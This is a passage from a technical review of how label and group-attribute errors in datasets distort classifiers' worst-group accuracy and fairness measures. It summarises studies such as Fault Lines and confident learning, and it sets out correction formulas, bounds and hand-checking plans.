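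They added no errors and scored every model against the recorded labels. They argue that group attributes are often more reliable in tabular data than in photographs, because people declare their own race or sex. In their supplement, they note that other researchers have documented many errors in COMPAS. They also note that a popular version of German Credit merges sex with marital status, so they used the original version. They don't estimate error rates for any dataset.

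Since the attribute alone defines the groups, test-label errors at the same rate in every group would shrink the trees' lead without reversing it. The effect of training-label errors is harder to predict.

### How *Fault Lines* adds errors

In *Fault Lines*, Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) tested 22 types of classifier on 15 tabular datasets with artificial label errors. The classifiers include boosted trees, neural networks, fairness methods and Group DRO. The datasets have from about 2,000 to 4 million training rows.

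The study describes six patterns of error but concentrates on two. Under random noise, every label has the same chance of being flipped, from 5% to 50%. Under what it calls biased noise, the errors fall in one group and go mostly in one direction. In the hypertension data, for example, some people in poverty who have hypertension are recorded as not having it, and all other labels stay the same. The table lists the groups that received biased noise.

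| Group with wrong labels | Prediction tasks | Group's share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Race | hospital readmission, food stamps, income, unemployment, public health insurance | 20–29% |
| Age | death in intensive care, length of stay in intensive care | 29–30% |
| Missing answers or demographic data | voting, lead in the blood | 26–33% |
| Poverty | hypertension | 25% |
| Veteran status | college completion rates | 26% |
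| High body mass index | diabetes | 31% |
| High heart rate | sepsis | 19% |
| Late payments | loan repayment | 21% |
| Many attempts at exercises | student answers | 19% |

Jackson and colleagues set the noise rate within the group at 30%, which they describe as about 7% of all labels, ranging from 5.7% to 10%. These figures assume that 30% of all the group's labels are wrong, which can't be true in every dataset if the errors go in one direction. In the intensive-care data, for example, the errors mostly turn deaths into survivals, but only about 8% of the records are deaths. The real noise rate may therefore be much lower in some datasets.

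The test labels almost certainly stayed clean, although the paper never states this outright. Several models averaged about 84% accuracy with 30% to 40% random noise. If the test labels had the same noise, even a perfect model would be expected to score only 60% to 70%. The validation labels were probably clean too, since Jackson and colleagues warn that noisy validation data could make the differences between models larger.

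### Random errors do limited damage

The table shows average accuracy and AUC (how well a model ranks positives above negatives, where guessing gives 50%) for the eight models in the paper's tables.

| Model | Accuracy, no noise | Accuracy, 30–40% noise | AUC, no noise | AUC, 30–40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-GBDT (boosting with a noise-tolerant loss) | 85.4% | 84.3% | 83.0% | 79.0% |
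| CatBoost (boosting) | 85.1% | 83.6% | 84.0% | 78.8% |
| FT Transformer | 85.1% | 84.0% | 82.4% | 81.0% |
| ResNet | 83.8% | 82.0% | 81.0% | 76.9% |
| Simple neural network | 83.2% | 82.2% | 78.2% | 73.9% |
| Support vector machine (SVM) | 83.4% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 82.0% | 78.3% | 78.5% | 70.6% |
| MixUp (trains on blends of examples) | 77.1% | 73.5% | 77.1% | 72.7% |

The best models lose only 1 to 1.5 points of accuracy. Robust-GBDT trained on very noisy labels is still more accurate than an SVM trained on clean ones.

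There is a simple reason why a good model can survive so many random errors. If a person's true chance of a positive label is p and a share e of all labels are flipped, the chance that the recorded label is positive is

e + (1 − 2e)p.

If e is below one half, this is above one half whenever p is. The most likely recorded answer is therefore still the right one, and a model with enough data can learn it. The noise lowers accuracy mainly by making the pattern harder to find. This fits the finding that CatBoost and the SVM lost more accuracy on datasets with many columns relative to rows.

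Accuracy understates the damage. Always predicting the more common class would score roughly 76% to 79% on average across the 15 datasets, so CatBoost started only 6 to 9 points above that baseline. Its AUC fell by 5 points. Jackson and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of accuracy up to 40% noise, but differences of almost 6 points were apparently also insignificant in their test.

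Random noise also widened some gaps between groups and narrowed others. On the college data, 30% noise nearly doubled the SVM's gap in error rates between veterans and non-veterans, from 0.065 to 0.124. On the hospital readmission data, the same noise slightly narrowed the gap between racial groups.

### Errors in one group do more

When label noise is biased, the most likely recorded label can differ from the most likely true label. Suppose 30% of the people in poverty who have hypertension are recorded as healthy. For someone in poverty with a true risk p, the chance of a recorded diagnosis is 0.7p, which is above one half only if p is above 71%. A model that learns the recorded labels perfectly will therefore classify people in poverty as healthy if their risk is between 50% and 71%, but will apply the normal 50% threshold to everyone else. More data recorded the same way can't fix this,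 because the errors are in the labels the model is learning to predict.

Jackson and colleagues found that biased noise reduced ResNet's AUC by an average of 4.4%, although only about 7% of the labels were wrong. Random noise caused a similar drop (5.0%) only at levels of 30% to 40%.

The gaps between groups widened much more. One measure, equality of opportunity, compares the share of real positives that the model finds in each group. That gap grew by about 22 percentage points on average. A broader measure, equalised odds, also compares false alarms, and it worsened by up to 0.35, depending on the model. ResNet's AUC and fairness both got much worse on voting and sepsis. On income and public health insurance, its fairness got worse while its AUC barely changed, and on deaths in intensive care the opposite happened.

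Biased noise differs from random noise in two ways, since its errors affect only one group and go mostly in one direction. Confining errors to one group would not by itself move the 50% threshold. *GFLC* (2025), a paper on correcting labels, helps separate the two effects by adding errors only for applicants aged 50 or over while flipping both classes at the same rate. A model given each applicant's age could still learn the right decisions, because the formula for random noise applies within the group. The direction of the errors may therefore explain much of the harm in *Fault Lines*.

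### How accuracy can stay at 97% while gaps widen

The clearest example is the unemployment data, where accuracy stayed at about 97% under biased noise but the equality-of-opportunity gap rose to between 0.35 and 0.69 for some models and to 0.79 for logistic regression.

Accuracy is not very informative here because only about 3.5% of the people are unemployed, so a model that never predicted unemployment would be right about 96.5% of the time. The targeted racial group makes up 23% of the data, and its unemployed members only about 0.8%. Identifying 60% of them instead of none would raise overall accuracy by only half a percentage point, and a few extra false positives could cancel that gain.

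These gaps differ from low worst-group accuracy. The biased noise in this dataset mostly records employed people as unemployed, so a model trained on it probably identifies more of the group's unemployed members but also misclassifies more of its employed members as unemployed. The gap can therefore widen because the model correctly identifies more unemployed people in one group, without identifying any fewer in the other.

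Similarly, a model with no gap can still be very poor. The two transformers had almost no gap on this dataset before the noise was added. A model that never predicts unemployment also has no gap, but if groups combine race with employment status, its worst-group accuracy is zero. *Fault Lines* does not report worst-group accuracy, so its results can't show how often this happened.

Some of the percentage changes are also hard to interpret. The paper's abstract reports that the simple neural network's gap in predictive parity grew by 700% on the unemployment data. Predictive parity compares how often positive predictions are right in each group. A 700% increase could be a rise from 0.01 to 0.08 or from 0.1 to 0.8, and only the second would be drastic.

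More complex error patterns can be even harder to notice. When errors affected only people in two chosen groups at once, CatBoost's accuracy on the unemployment data fell by just 0.12%, while gaps for minority groups rose sharply. On hospital readmissions, Jackson and colleagues made label errors more common for older patients, but the gap in error rates was larger for patients aged 30 to 40. Checking only the group with the most label errors would have missed this larger gap, which they attribute to false positives caused by the inflated labels of older patients.

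### What happened to the ranking

On clean data, CatBoost, a boosting method, has the highest average AUC, followed by Robust-GBDT and then the FT Transformer, a neural network that learns which columns to weight most heavily for each row. With 30% to 40% random noise, the FT Transformer ranks first and CatBoost third.

That change may be partly an artefact. The FT Transformer's averages leave out two datasets that had too many columns for it, while CatBoost's averages include both, and noise tends to do more damage to datasets with many columns.

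With biased noise, the FT Transformer's best AUC was higher than XGBoost's on 10 of 13 datasets, and its average loss of AUC was a third smaller. If the two models were equally good, one or the other would win on at least 10 of 13 datasets about 9% of the time, so the count alone is modest evidence. The paper doesn't give the same count for clean labels, so it isn't clear on how many datasets the noise changed which model did better.

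The comparison also uses each model's best settings. Across all the settings tried, the FT Transformer's accuracy varied more than XGBoost's (a standard deviation of 6.2% against 2.0%), and its average performance fell more under biased noise. A developer with noisy validation labels might not find the good settings, so XGBoost could be the safer choice.

Group DRO falls from fifth to last in AUC among the eight tabulated models, which fits its known tendency to concentrate on losses caused by wrong labels. But its averages leave out six of the 15 datasets, so most comparisons are unreliable. The fairest comparison is with MixUp, whose averages leave out the same number for the same reason. Group DRO leads MixUp by 1.4 points of AUC without noise and trails it by 2.1 points with 30% to 40% noise. In accuracy, however, Group DRO stays almost 5 points ahead of MixUp and rises from seventh to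 sixth overall because the SVM loses more.

Group DRO may not have protected the groups defined by race or poverty. Jackson and colleagues explain that it could not run on six datasets because it is a "domain generalization" model, meaning one that learns from several sources of data, such as different regions. Its groups were therefore probably those sources.

A variant called Label Group DRO did especially badly on the unemployment data. Its fairness gap was at most 0.013 without noise but grew by about 0.9 under biased noise, a larger increase than logistic regression's.

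### When a fairness rule makes the worst group worse

Training under a fairness constraint did not reliably solve the problem either. *Fault Lines* includes three methods that do this with LightGBM. The most stable, FairEG, lost only 0.8% to 3.6% of its AUC under biased noise, but its AUC on clean data was already 24% below CatBoost's. For another, FairRS, one of the gaps grew by more than 300%.

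*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) uses a small example to show how such a constraint can backfire. Group A has 400 people, all correctly labelled. Group B has 600, a quarter of them mislabelled. Each person has two yes-or-no features. The constraint requires the classifier to find the same share of each group's recorded positives. The paper's counts give these results.

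| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy without the constraint | 100% | 83% |
| True accuracy with the constraint | 50% | 83% |
| Recorded positives found with the constraint | 50% | 50% |
| True positives found with the constraint | 50% | 67% |

The constrained classifier looks perfectly fair on the recorded labels, but it finds a larger share of the true positives in group B than in group A. It also lowers true worst-group accuracy from 83% to 50%, harming the group whose labels were correct. Wang, Liu and Levy report similar harm on real datasets, where enforcing equality of opportunity on noisy labels could produce classifiers that cannot tell the classes apart.

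### The same risk score can mean different things

Group-dependent noise can also distort a model's risk scores even when its yes-or-no decisions stay the same. Suppose that 30% of the positives in one group go unrecorded. If a model that has learned the recorded labels perfectly gives someone in that group a risk of 35%, the true risk is 35%/0.7, or 50%. In a group with correct labels, the same score corresponds to a true risk of 35%.

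Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025) prove in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* that, if scores fit the recorded labels equally well in every group, a score can mean different things in different groups only when the groups have different noise rates. Noise at the same rate in every group, like the uniform flips that Adebayo and colleagues used, doesn't cause this problem because it distorts each group's scores in the same way.

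They tested the effect by adding errors to one group in each of four tabular datasets, at a rate that depended on the class, and scoring the models on clean test labels. The calibration gap in the table is the average difference between what a score means in one group and what it means overall.

| Dataset | AUC, noisy training labels | AUC, clean training labels | Calibration gap, noisy | Calibration gap, clean |
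|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 73.1% | 85.4% | 0.040 | 0.003 |
| UCI Adult | 89.9% | 91.9% | 0.029 | 0.013 |
| Bar exam results | 58.1% | 83.8% | 0.108 | 0.018 |
| Crime rates | 74.1% | 82.5% | 0.075 | 0.046 |

Noise widened the gap on all four datasets. On the crime data, more than half of the gap was present without added noise. That dataset has fewer than 2,000 rows, and a small test set can produce an apparent gap by chance.

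No training method was best everywhere. One standard correction uses the known error rates to adjust the model's predictions during training. It raised AUC from 73.1% to 80.1% on the income data but lowered it from 58.1% to 43.6% on the bar exam data, which is worse than random guessing.

Zhang and colleagues designed a penalty that discourages scores from having different meanings in different groups. Adding it to ordinary training reduced the gap on all four datasets. On the income data, however, the gap fell only from 0.040 to 0.033, which is still about ten times the gap with clean labels. The researchers also knew the true error rates and used clean validation labels to choose settings, which is more help than developers usually have.

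### Wrong group attributes, and noise in the test data

Wrong group attributes can change a tabular model's predictions if the model uses the attribute as an input. Ghosh and colleagues also measured how much each of the 14 classifiers from the previous section relied on recorded sex. The two classifiers with no fairness goal had shown changes in fairness with noise on three datasets. On the fourth, the law school data, they gave sex little weight. Four classifiers that performed badly gave sex more weight than any other feature.

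Ghosh and colleagues flipped the recorded sex before splitting the data, so models that used sex as an input received wrong values during training and at test time. The changes in fairness therefore reflect both learning from wrong records and predicting from them.

Vargas and Delgadillo (2026), in *Analysis of Performance and Fairness of Classification Algorithms*, tested noise in the target label, in the group attribute and in both. They flipped up to 40% of the values in four datasets (UCI Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and a set of student records), then trained a random forest, an SVM and a logistic regression. Accuracy generally fell with label noise but hardly changed with attribute noise, and adding both kinds gave much the same results as label noise alone. The fairness gap stayed level or shrank.

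They also added the noise before splitting the data, but unlike Ghosh and colleagues, they scored the models against the noisy records. Much of what they found could therefore come from noise in the test data rather than harm to the models. If a model's true accuracy stayed at 85%, flipping 30% of the test labels would lower its measured accuracy by 21 points to 64%, and flipping 40% would lower it by 28 points to 57%. In *Fault Lines*, which scored models on clean labels, the SVM lost only about 5 points at these noise levels.

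The steady fairness gap could also be an artefact. Their score resembles Ghosh and colleagues', but it averages the absolute values of the two differences, so they can't cancel. Random attribute errors shrink both differences. With groups of equal size and 40% of the attributes wrong, the measured gap would be only a fifth of the true one.

Label errors can leave the score unchanged for a different reason. They mix truly positive and truly negative examples within each group, so each measured difference includes part of the other. If the two classes are equally common in both groups and both differences have the same sign, the average does not change. Vargas and Delgadillo warn that noise may make a model look fairer than it is.

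On COMPAS, accuracy did not fall consistently as label noise increased, which remains puzzling. Gardner and colleagues' best models reached 70% to 74% on the recorded COMPAS labels, but no model can be expected to score above 60% if 40% of the test labels are flipped at random.

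## How can worst-group accuracy be estimated when labels and attributes are noisy?

Researchers who inject errors know which records they changed, so they can compare the noisy score with the true one. With real data, evaluators have to check records by hand, correct the score using known error rates, or work out the range of scores that the errors allow. They have to make more assumptions when they can check fewer records.

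### Checking records by hand

Checking the 180 recorded blond men in CelebA's test set removes anyone who isn't a blond man, but it can't find blond men who were recorded as something else. Looking for them among the men the model classifies as blond inflates the group's measured accuracy, because it adds only those the model gets right.

Suppose that 20 of the 180 men recorded as blond are not blond, and that the model classifies all 20 as non-blond and correctly classifies 144 of the other 160. Suppose also that 35 of the 7,535 men recorded as non-blond are blond, and that the model classifies 20 of those 35 as blond.

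| Men counted | Correct | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The 180 recorded blond men | 144 of 180 | 80.0% |
| After removing the 20 who are not blond | 144 of 160 | 90.0% |
| After adding hidden blond men whom the model calls blond | 164 of 180 | 91.1% |
| All true blond men | 164 of 195 | 84.1% |

To find the other 15, the evaluator has to search among men the model classifies as non-blond, using something other than the model's predictions. The following plan uses hair brightness, and a separate classifier to look for wrong gender labels.

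| Recorded as | Number | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 180 | all |
| Non-blond men whom the model calls blond | about 150 | all |
| Other non-blond men with the lightest hair | 1,000 | all |
| Remaining non-blond men | about 6,385 | 500 at random |
| Blond women whose gender the separate classifier doubts | 200 | all |
| Other blond women | 2,280 | 300 at random |

The plan covers 2,330 photographs. Each blond man found in a fully checked row counts once. One found among the 500 randomly sampled men recorded as non-blond counts as about 13, because about one in 13 photographs in that row was sampled. The checkers should not see the recorded label or the model's answer. They should also mark borderline cases, since two of Wu and colleagues' annotators disagreed about blond hair in a tenth of photographs.

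If 12 of the 15 are among the 1,000 with the lightest hair, the random sample will probably include none of the other three, and the estimate will be 85.4% (164 of 192). But a sample of 500 could easily miss up to about 36 blond men, so the true accuracy could be as low as 72%. If 1,650 were checked at random instead, the number missed could be up to about 10, and the lower limit would rise to 81%.

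Ranking two models takes less work, because the evaluator needs to check only the photographs on which they disagree, including those not recorded as blond men. If the models disagree on 3% of the test set, the evaluator checks about 600 photographs. The model that classifies more of the true blond men among them correctly is the more accurate on that group, though this check doesn't reveal how accurate either model is.

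When a classifier has guessed the group attributes, its uncertainty can help choose which guesses to check. Awasthi and colleagues tested this on UCI Adult by repeatedly looking up the recorded gender of the high earners whose gender a classifier was least sure of, and keeping its guesses for everyone else. This method needed far fewer checks than random sampling to estimate the performance gap between men and women accurately. Its weakness is that it checks the classifier's confident mistakes last.

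### Correcting a score with known error rates

If a share e of a group's target labels are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes, the earlier formula for groups defined by the attribute alone can be turned round:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e).

A group with a measured accuracy of 70% and 10% wrong labels has an estimated true accuracy of 75%. In practice, the label error rate is also an estimate. If someone rechecked 200 labels and found 20 errors, the true error rate could plausibly be between 7% and 15%, which would put the corrected accuracy between 73% and 79%.

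For wrong group attributes, let m₁ and m₂ be the measured accuracies of the recorded minority and majority. As before, α is the share of the recorded minority that truly belongs to the majority, and β is the reverse. Solving the two mixture equations gives

true minority accuracy = [ (1 − β)m₁ − αm₂ ] / (1 − α − β).

In the earlier example of 1,000 people with 10% of attributes flipped, the measured accuracies were 77.5% and 94.6%, α was 50% and β was 1.2%. The formula recovers the true minority accuracy of 60%.

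Both formulas divide by a number that shrinks as error rates rise, which magnifies random variation. The table shows the 95% margins around the corrected accuracy, assuming the error rates are known exactly.

| Records flipped | Wrong labels: group of 200, 75% accurate | Wrong attributes: minority of 100 in 1,000, 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | ±6 points | ±10 points |
| 10% | ±8 points | ±12 points |
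| 20% | ±11 points | ±16 points |
| 30% | ±17 points | ±23 points |
| 40% | ±35 points | ±44 points |

Correction is much less reliable when the target label helps define a small group. In an earlier example, 1% of CelebA's non-blond men were recorded as blond, which lowered a model's measured accuracy on blond men from 90% to 64%. An evaluator who knows the rate is exactly 1% can recover the 90%, but assuming a rate of 0.8% gives 83%, and assuming 1.2% gives 98%. Estimating the rate to within 0.2 points would require checking nearly 10,000 non-blond men, more than the test set contains. Checking the 255 men recorded as blond would be much easier.

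The correction for attributes also depends on independence. Independence roughly held in Awasthi and colleagues' test with footballers, where correcting the estimates with error rates from 250 players of known nationality reduced the average error from 8.3 points to 4.6. With only 100 known players, the corrected estimate was off by 5.4 points, compared with 8.4 for an estimate of the gap from those 100 players alone.

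On UCI Adult, where errors in the gender attribute were related to the income model's mistakes, the uncorrected estimate was the most accurate. Related errors can make the measured gap too large, and the correction can only enlarge it further because it divides the gap by a factor below one.

In the insurance data of Xin and colleagues (2026), correcting for mixing raises the estimated difference in premium between Black and White voters from $3.42 to $5.32, twice the true $2.66. The same correction moves the estimate for Asian voters closer to the true $2.04, from $1.77 to $2.15.

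Awasthi and colleagues also give a formula that doesn't assume independence, but it needs attribute error rates for the people the model classified correctly as well as for the whole group. Estimating these rates requires data on people whose true label and true attribute are both known.

### Estimating error rates from several guesses

*Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) estimates the error rates without any checked records, by comparing three guesses for each person. Suppose three programs independently guess a two-valued attribute, each with probability e of being wrong. All three then agree on a share 1 − 3e(1 − e) of people. If they agree on 37%, e must be 30%, provided they do better than chance. The full method allows a different error rate for each true group, then uses those rates to correct for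 the mixing of true groups within the guessed groups.

If the programs make the same mistakes, they agree more often and seem more accurate than they are, to the point that three copies of one program would appear perfect.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS with three programs that guess race from names and are right 69% of the time on average. The gap between Black and other defendants in how often a model predicts reoffending was about 20 percentage points. Without correction, the estimates were off by 41% to 51% of the true gap, and the guessed races made random forests look fairer than decision trees when the opposite was true.

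Correcting with one set of error rates for the whole dataset reduced the error to between 11% and 31%. Estimating separate error rates for each predicted class, as the theory recommends, worked less well, and for two of the seven models it was slightly worse than no correction. One reason could be that programs that all rely on names probably make some of the same mistakes.

On CelebA, Zhu and colleagues added random errors to a gender classifier's output and simulated the other two guesses. When the classifier was 58% accurate, the uncorrected estimate of a similar gap had an error of 78%, and both versions of the correction reduced it to 20% or less. But at 82% accuracy, using one set of rates for everyone raised the error from 7% to 21%, while using separate rates lowered it to 5%. An evaluator without true attributes would struggle to tell which version to trust.

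### Bounds for biased target labels

An evaluator who knows roughly how many labels are wrong, but not which ones, can still calculate the lowest and highest possible true accuracy for a group. When the attribute alone defines the groups, a group's true accuracy can't differ from its measured accuracy by more than its share of wrong labels. For example, a group with a measured accuracy of 86% and 10% wrong labels has a true accuracy between 76% and 96%.

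Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, apply this kind of analysis to tools that predict reoffending. The records show who was arrested again, so they miss people who reoffended without being caught. For simplicity, the researchers assume that everyone who was arrested again had reoffended and that the records for Black defendants are correct. They then ask what would change if some share of white defendants had reoffended without being caught.

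In the COMPAS data, a share of 12% would make the two races' reoffending rates equal. As recorded, the tool rates 23% of white defendants who were not rearrested as high risk, and 48% of those who were rearrested as low risk. If 39% of white defendants were rearrested, the formulas give the following accuracies.

| Hidden reoffenders (12% of white defendants) | Accuracy on white reoffenders | Accuracy on white non-reoffenders |
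|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 77% |
| All rated low risk | 40% | 71% |
| All rated high risk | 63% | 96% |

The true accuracy on white reoffenders exceeds 52% only if the tool recognises reoffenders who were not caught more often than those who were. Fogliato and colleagues consider that unlikely, so the true figure is probably lower.

The analysis can also show how much noise would overturn a finding. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk tool from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. If 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest, the tool could have been equally well calibrated for both races. Determining whether that many did requires evidence about policing that the dataset doesn't contain.

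The ranges quickly become too wide to be useful. COMPAS has an AUC of about 0.69 for white defendants. With 5% hidden reoffenders, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. With 12%, it could be anywhere from 0.51, which is barely better than guessing, to 0.84.

### Bounds when nobody recorded the group

In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) study the case where one dataset has a model's decisions, another has people's race, and the two share only proxies such as surname or postcode. They prove that the gap between groups generally can't be determined exactly, however large both datasets are, unless the proxies perfectly predict either the group or the outcomes.

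Suppose a group makes up a share p of a neighbourhood and the model is right about a share c of everyone there. The share of residents who both belong to the group and receive a correct prediction lies between

max(0, p + c − 1) and min(p, c).

Suppose two neighbourhoods are the same size. Group B makes up 80% of the first, where the model is 90% accurate, and 20% of the second, where it is 80% accurate. Everyone else belongs to group A. Adding the fewest and the most correct predictions B could have in each neighbourhood puts the model's accuracy on B between 70% and 100%. The same range applies to A. The groups are equal in size overall, so their accuracies must average to the overall accuracy of 85%, and if one is 70% the other is 100%. Worst-group accuracy is therefore between 70% and 85%, but the data don't determine which group has the lower accuracy.

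Kallus and colleagues calculated such bounds on racial gaps in approval rates for about 14,900 mortgage applications, using county and income as proxies for race. Every range contained the true gap, which they knew from self-reported race, but also contained zero, so they couldn't tell from the proxies alone which race had the higher approval rate.

Their bounds were more useful for warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely between patients. An algorithm recommended a high or low dose to 4,891 patients, and genetic variants served as proxies for race. Because these variants are closely related to both race and dose, the bounds showed that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm recommended one less often to Asian patients than to others. This is a difference in accuracy between groups defined by race and the target. The comparison between Black and White patients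 remained unclear.

Awasthi and colleagues point out that these ranges stay wide because the datasets have no people in common. Asking even a few hundred people for their race could therefore narrow them more than collecting millions of extra postcodes.

### Automatic cleaning

Software can also search for label errors and remove or reverse them. In *AQuA*, Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023) note that many of these methods treat a model's low confidence in a recorded label as a sign of error, and that most studies delete the flagged examples.

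A widely used method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on part of the data and use it to predict class probabilities for examples it has not seen, repeating this until every example has a prediction.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over all examples labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
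3. Flag an example if its predicted probability for a different class reaches that class's threshold.
4. Remove the flagged examples and train again, giving more weight to classes that lost many examples.

Separate thresholds for each class stop the method from flagging a whole class just because the model is less confident about it, but they don't protect a small group within a class. The method assumes that the chance of a labelling error depends only on the true class, so it treats blond men and blond women alike.

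Suppose the threshold for "not blond" on CelebA is 96%. An ordinary model that relies on gender might assign at least that probability of "not blond" to 60 of the 180 blond men, even if every label is right. If the model classifies 86 of the 180 correctly, deleting those 60 from the test set would raise its measured accuracy on blond men from 48% to 72% without any change to the model. Deleting such men from the training data would remove examples that could teach it not to rely on gender.

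Examples flagged as mislabelled may not be the ones people would question. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the label errors confident learning identified in CIFAR-10 did not match well with those that people recognised.

*Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making* (Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues, 2023) measures how data cleaning affects trained models. The researchers evaluated 26,400 models on five datasets about income, credit and heart disease, to which they added no errors. To clean labels, they ran a confident-learning program and flipped every label it flagged in the training data, but left the test labels unchanged. They measured fairness by the gaps between groups in precision (how many positive predictions are right) and recall (how many real positives the model finds). Each of the 42 label-cleaning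 configurations combined a dataset, sensitive attribute, fairness measure and type of model, and covered 100 trained models.

| Effect of cleaning labels | Accuracy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 38 | 10 |
| No significant change | 4 | 18 |
| Worse | 0 | 14 |

Accuracy improved in 13 of the 14 configurations where fairness got worse, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have approved the cleaning in those 13.

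Fairness worsened in 14 cases after label cleaning and improved in 10, which is too close to show that cleaning harms fairness more often than it helps. The evidence of harm is stronger for replacing outliers (unusual values), where fairness worsened in 74 configurations and improved in 31. Guha and colleagues had no verified labels, so they couldn't tell whether the flagged labels were wrong. Errors in the test labels could also have distorted the fairness gaps they measured.

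### Datasets with two sets of labels

A few datasets record both a biased label and a more reliable one for each person. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) uses one with 856 school students. The biased labels are people's predictions of how each student would do, and the more reliable ones are the actual results. Scoring the same model on both sets of labels shows how much real labelling errors distort the measurement, without assuming that the errors are random.

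Defrance and colleagues trained models with ten fairness methods on the biased labels. Fairer models were less accurate when scored against test labels with the same bias, but more accurate when scored against the actual results. The methods that had offered the best trade-off on the biased labels also did worse on the actual results. Real errors in the test labels caused this reversal, which random flips would be unlikely to produce.

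The experiment used the actual results only for testing, so it doesn't show how much better the models would have been if trained on them. The dataset is also too small to measure each group's accuracy precisely. Dividing all 856 students by sex, two levels of parental education and outcome would give groups of about 107 on average, with a margin of error of about 8 points around an accuracy of 75%. Wrong guesses about students' futures also may not resemble annotators' mistakes about photographs.

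### Figures to report with worst-group accuracy

Readers cannot judge the effect of noise from a single percentage. The table lists the figures they need, with examples that continue the invented CelebA check where possible.

| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct answers and size of the worst group | 144 of 180 |
| Wrong records found inside the group | 20 of 180 checked |
| Members found in other groups, and how the checkers searched | 32 among 1,150 selected non-blond men, none in a random 500 |
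| Corrected score, with a range for members still missing | 85%, or as low as 72% |
| Sampling margin of the corrected score | ±5 points |
| Checked members that only one of two leading models gets right | 9 for one model, 6 for the other |
| Source of the group attribute, and its error rate among right and wrong predictions | annotators; 1% and 4% |
| Source of the training, validation and test labels | the same annotators for all three |

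The attribute error rates need to be separate because we can't tell from a single rate whether the attribute errors are related to the model's mistakes. The source of the labels matters because a model may have learned the errors of the annotators who labelled its training data.
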